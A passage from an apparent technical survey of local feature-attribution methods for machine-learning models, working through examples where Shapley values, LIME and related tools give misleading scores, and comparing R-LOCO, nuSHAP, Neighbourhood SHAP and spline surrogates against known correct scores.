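That test measured predictions. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, examine the scores themselves, using models for which the correct features are known. They propose a minimum standard: a feature should get no importance if it neither affects the model's output nor is statistically related to a feature that does. The standard would tolerate a score for savings in the example above, because savings are correlated with income. To rule out that complication, they make all the features independent. One of their models is

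f(x) = x₁ + x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0, and x₃ + x₄ if x₆ > 0

where each feature is spread evenly from −1 to 1. For an input with x₆ = −0.5, the model uses only x₁ and x₂, but x₃ still gets a Shapley value. If we add x₃ before x₆, the expected prediction changes by x₃/2, because the second rule applies half the time. If we add it after x₆, nothing changes. Both orders are equally likely, so the score is x₃/4. By the same reasoning, the score of x₁ is 3x₁/4. For an input with x₁ = 0.2 and x₃ = 0.9, the ignored feature scores 0.225 and the used one 0.15.

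This breaks only a local form of the standard, because x₃ does affect the output for other inputs. If the model never used x₃, the Shapley value of x₃ would be zero.

LIME has the same difficulty for a different reason. With six features and the default settings, a sample outside the input's bin for x₆ loses only about 10 per cent of its weight. Every sample on the other side of the switch at x₆ = 0 loses this weight, but so do half of those on the input's own side, because each side contains two bins. The samples that follow the input's rule therefore carry only 51 per cent of the total weight, and the surrogate averages the two rules almost equally. Its coefficient for x₁ reflects 51 per cent of the effect x₁ has under its own rule, and its coefficient for x₃ reflects 49 per cent.

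*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a more extreme example with two on/off features. The model predicts 1 whenever x₁ is on. When x₁ is off, it predicts 1.5 if x₂ is on and −0.5 if x₂ is off. For an input with both features on, turning off x₁ alone changes the prediction from 1 to 1.5, while turning off x₂ alone has no effect. Yet the Shapley value is 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. The value for x₁ is 0 because fixing x₁ first raises the expected prediction from 0.75 to 1, fixing it after x₂ lowers the expected prediction from 1.25 to 1, and the two changes cancel.

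They also describe a continuous model with the same problem, so the problem doesn't depend on jumps. Feature x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 0.5, although the model's slope at that input is at least 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Ranking the features by slope would have given the correct order.

Létoffé and colleagues call such scores misleading and want to replace them. They count a feature as relevant if it belongs to a set of features that fixes the prediction and would no longer do so if any of them were dropped. Their tool, nuSHAP, computes Shapley values for a game in which a set of features has value 1 if it fixes the prediction and 0 otherwise. On 11 data sets, they measured how much its ranking overlapped with SHAP's, with 1 meaning identical lists. The average overlap ranged from 0.00 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flowers. The choice of definition thus makes a large practical difference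 to the ranking, but the comparison does not establish which definition is better.

Shapley values divide the difference between this prediction and the average one, which is 0.25 in the on/off example. Someone who knows only that x₂ is on should expect a higher prediction than average. The arithmetic is right, but a score of 0 misleads a reader who takes it to mean that x₁ did not affect the prediction.

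### Comparing an input with similar ones

The Shapley values in these examples compare the input with the whole population. To make the comparison local, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose Neighbourhood SHAP, the version that performed better on the deceptive model. When a feature is absent, Neighbourhood SHAP averages the model's predictions over replacement values from the data, giving more weight to records that resemble the input.

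Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained a model's prediction of bicycle hires on a day with a normalised temperature of 0.82, well above the median of 0.50. The ordinary Shapley value for temperature was positive, but the score was negative when they used a narrow neighbourhood. Both can be correct, since a hot day may have more hires than an average day but fewer than a slightly cooler one. As support, they note that temperature and hires have a correlation of 0.47 over all days and −0.08 among days within 0.05 of this temperature. However, the second correlation is very weak, and both describe the data rather than the model.

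A neighbourhood can be too narrow. As the width shrinks, the replacement values approach the input's own values, so every score approaches zero. The scores also become noisier when there is little data nearby. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting each score against the width, which needs no further queries because the same predictions can be reweighted. The plot would show the width at which the temperature score changes sign.

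They also warn against fitting a straight line around the input. In their example, the output is 2x₂² when x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise. At x₂ = 2, the correct slope for x₂ is therefore 8 when x₁ is positive and −4 otherwise. A local linear fit gave x₂ a clearly positive score for x₁ from −0.4 to 0, where raising x₂ lowers the output. The fit had included samples with positive x₁, where the slope is larger.

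### Grouping inputs by the features they depend on

Amoukou and Brunel use R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates) to try to avoid this mixing. It needs a fixed set of inputs and predictions but no further access to the black box.

1. R-LOCO trains one model on all the features and one more for each feature, with that feature left out.
2. For every record, it calculates how much the error grows when each feature is missing. This gives the record a list of importances.
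3. It clusters the records by these lists instead of by their feature values.
4. It averages the lists in each cluster, and every member gets the averages as its scores. A new input joins the cluster whose records are closest to it.

In the model with the switch, leaving out x₁ adds x₁² to the squared error when x₆ ≤ 0 and nothing otherwise. Records that follow different rules therefore have different lists, so the clustering can separate them. If the separation is perfect, x₁ and x₂ score ⅓ in one cluster and 0 in the other.

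Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a cluster lies entirely within one region of a piecewise linear model, its scores do not depend on the coefficients in other regions. This cannot be true for x₆, the feature that switches between the two rules, because leaving it out adds (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)²/4 to the squared error, which depends on both rules. They exclude switching features from the evaluation in their experiments.

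The experiments used the model above, a second with squares and square roots, and a third with interactions. The table gives the share of the locally used features that each method ranked at the top, over 50 runs. LOCO is the same importance measure averaged over the whole data set.

| Method | Linear pieces | Curved pieces | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| R-LOCO given the correct regions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
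| LOCO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shapley values | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

LIME's 0.53 on the linear pieces is plausible because its surrogate averages the two rules almost equally. The 0.41 for Shapley values is harder to explain. Exact Shapley values, with scores of 3x₁/4 and x₃/4, would rank the right features in the top two about 80 per cent of the time. Much of the shortfall must therefore come from something other than the theoretical flaw, perhaps the way the experiment estimated or ranked the values.

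The test checks only whether a method lists the right features. R-LOCO's scores have no sign and do not depend on an input's exact position in its cluster, so an input with x₁ = 0 can get the same score for x₁ as one with x₁ = 1. Amoukou and Brunel also give a case where the clustering fails. If the model is x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when it is negative, both features have an importance of x₂² on either side of x₁ = 0, so the lists are identical even though the slope for x₂ changes from −1 to 1. Adding signed errors to the lists would separate the two sides.

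The correct scores are unknown on real data, so the test was how much a boosted tree ensemble's performance fell when the highest-ranked features were set to zero. R-LOCO did best on diabetes data. On California house prices, it was best at picking the three most important features, but a method that looks for regions where explanation methods agree did slightly better on the rest.

### Models with known scores

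In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) read the correct scores directly from simple models, including logistic regression and naive Bayes. In both, the logarithm of the odds is a sum with one term per feature, and the researchers used that term as the feature's correct score. In logistic regression, the term is the feature's weight times its value. Naive Bayes gives a sum because it treats features as independent within each class. The researchers had each method explain the log odds instead of the probability.

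The table compares LIME, KernelSHAP and local permutation importance, with results averaged over 20 data sets. Local permutation importance replaces one feature with values from other records and averages the change in output. Lower Lipschitz estimates mean more stable scores.

| Measure | Model | LIME | KernelSHAP | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with correct scores | Logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
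| Rank correlation with correct scores | Naive Bayes | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Lipschitz estimate | Logistic regression | 2.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Lipschitz estimate | Naive Bayes | 2.62 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Permutation importance ranked the features best. LIME was the most accurate by cosine and Euclidean similarity, which compare the scores instead of their order, but it was also the least stable. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness are separate properties. They compared only three methods, which is limited evidence for this conclusion, and their stability test added noise as large as the features' standard deviation, so many of the "neighbours" were not close. But in a logistic regression the correct scores change whenever a feature does, so a perfectly stable explainer, with a Lipschitz estimate of 0, would be wrong.

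The researchers could not explain why permutation importance outperformed SHAP. By definition, the two should rank features the same way. When the log odds are a sum of separate terms, a feature's Shapley value is its term minus the term's average over the reference data. Permutation importance is the same number with the opposite sign, and the rankings ignore signs. The gap between 0.40 and 0.55 must therefore come from the reference data or the estimation, so it is not evidence that one definition is more accurate.

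Rescaling the features changed the results for logistic regression but had little effect for naive Bayes. With standardised features, LIME had a higher rank correlation than SHAP for logistic regression (0.50 against 0.40). With features scaled from 0 to 1, LIME fell to 0.15 and SHAP stayed at 0.40. The "correct" score for logistic regression is weight times value, which measures a feature's contribution relative to zero. Zero is the feature's average after standardising but its lowest value after scaling from 0 to 1, so the "correct" scores changed with the scaling. The scores for naive Bayes did not change, because they compare how likely a value is in each class, and rescaling leaves that ratio the same.

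Even for a fully readable model, feature scores are correct only relative to a reference. An explainer that uses a different reference can look inaccurate even when its scores are correct for that reference.

### A better fit from a curved surrogate

If a straight line fits badly, the analyst can fit a more flexible surrogate. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, do this with HF-LIME, which samples points from a ball around the input and fits a regression spline, a sum of bent lines called hinges. A hinge is zero on one side of a threshold t and rises linearly on the other, as in max(0, x − t) or max(0, t − x).

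The tests of HF-LIME covered five data sets, three kinds of black box and six kernel widths. Its average prediction error was 64.8 per cent lower than LIME's and 32 per cent lower than LEMON's. LEMON, an earlier method, fits a linear surrogate to samples from the same kind of ball, so the 32 per cent is the better estimate of what HF-LIME's spline adds. However, for a neural network trained on breast cancer data, at LIME's default kernel width, HF-LIME's error was higher than LEMON's (0.287 against 0.228).

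Shrestha and colleagues measured only prediction error, and what they call stability is how little that error varies from input to input. HF-LIME scores a feature by aggregating the coefficients of all the hinges that involve it. If that means adding them up, a perfect surrogate can give a badly wrong score. A spline can reproduce the income effect in the bank model with the bend exactly, apart from a constant:

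0.1 · max(0, income − 0.5) − 0.9 · max(0, 0.5 − income)

Income's two coefficients add up to −0.8, although a higher income always raises the prediction. Every applicant would get this score, whichever side of the bend they are on. A feature with a constant slope can even score zero, because its two hinge coefficients cancel out. Adding absolute values instead gives income a score of 1.0, which is close to the correct slope for B (0.9) but ten times the correct slope for A (0.1).

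The fitted spline has the correct slope at both inputs, 0.1 at A and 0.9 at B, so an analyst could use the slope at the input instead of combining coefficients from both sides of the bend. The spline is then more faithful than a single straight line, as long as the fit is accurate near the input and has not shifted weight between correlated features.

### In defence of a regional summary

Under all these tests, a score is wrong if it does not match the model's behaviour at the input. But a user may want to know the effect of a larger change, which the exact slope often predicts poorly. Suppose applicant B asks what would happen if their income rose from 0.45 to 0.55. In the model with the bend, the prediction would rise by 0.05. B's exact slope of 0.9 gives a rise of 0.09, while a regional slope of 0.5 gives the right answer. If income rose by only 0.01, the exact slope would be right and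 the regional slope would give little more than half the true effect.

Fidelity does support claims about how much the prediction changes between two points. If a surrogate's fidelity is at least θ at both points, the change it predicts differs from the black box's by at most 2(1 − θ), which is 0.10 when θ = 0.95. This holds even if the slopes differ greatly or the features are correlated, as long as both points lie in the region where the analyst has checked the fidelity. At θ = 0.95, the bound is of little use for changes smaller than 0.10.

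Inputs are also often imprecise. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts fitness from body weight, which varies during the day and which scales may misreport. The person may care more about the score for a range of weights than for one reading. For such cases, they propose Smoothed SHAP, a weighted average of the Shapley values of nearby inputs. Averaging over a wider range makes the scores change more slowly from input to input, but they reflect the model less well at any one input.

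A model gave a 42-year-old with a high income a 9 per cent chance of having one. The person's original Shapley values were positive for age and negative for education, and moderate smoothing reversed both signs. The smoothed scores would suit a description of similar people, but anyone investigating why the model got this person wrong would need the original scores.
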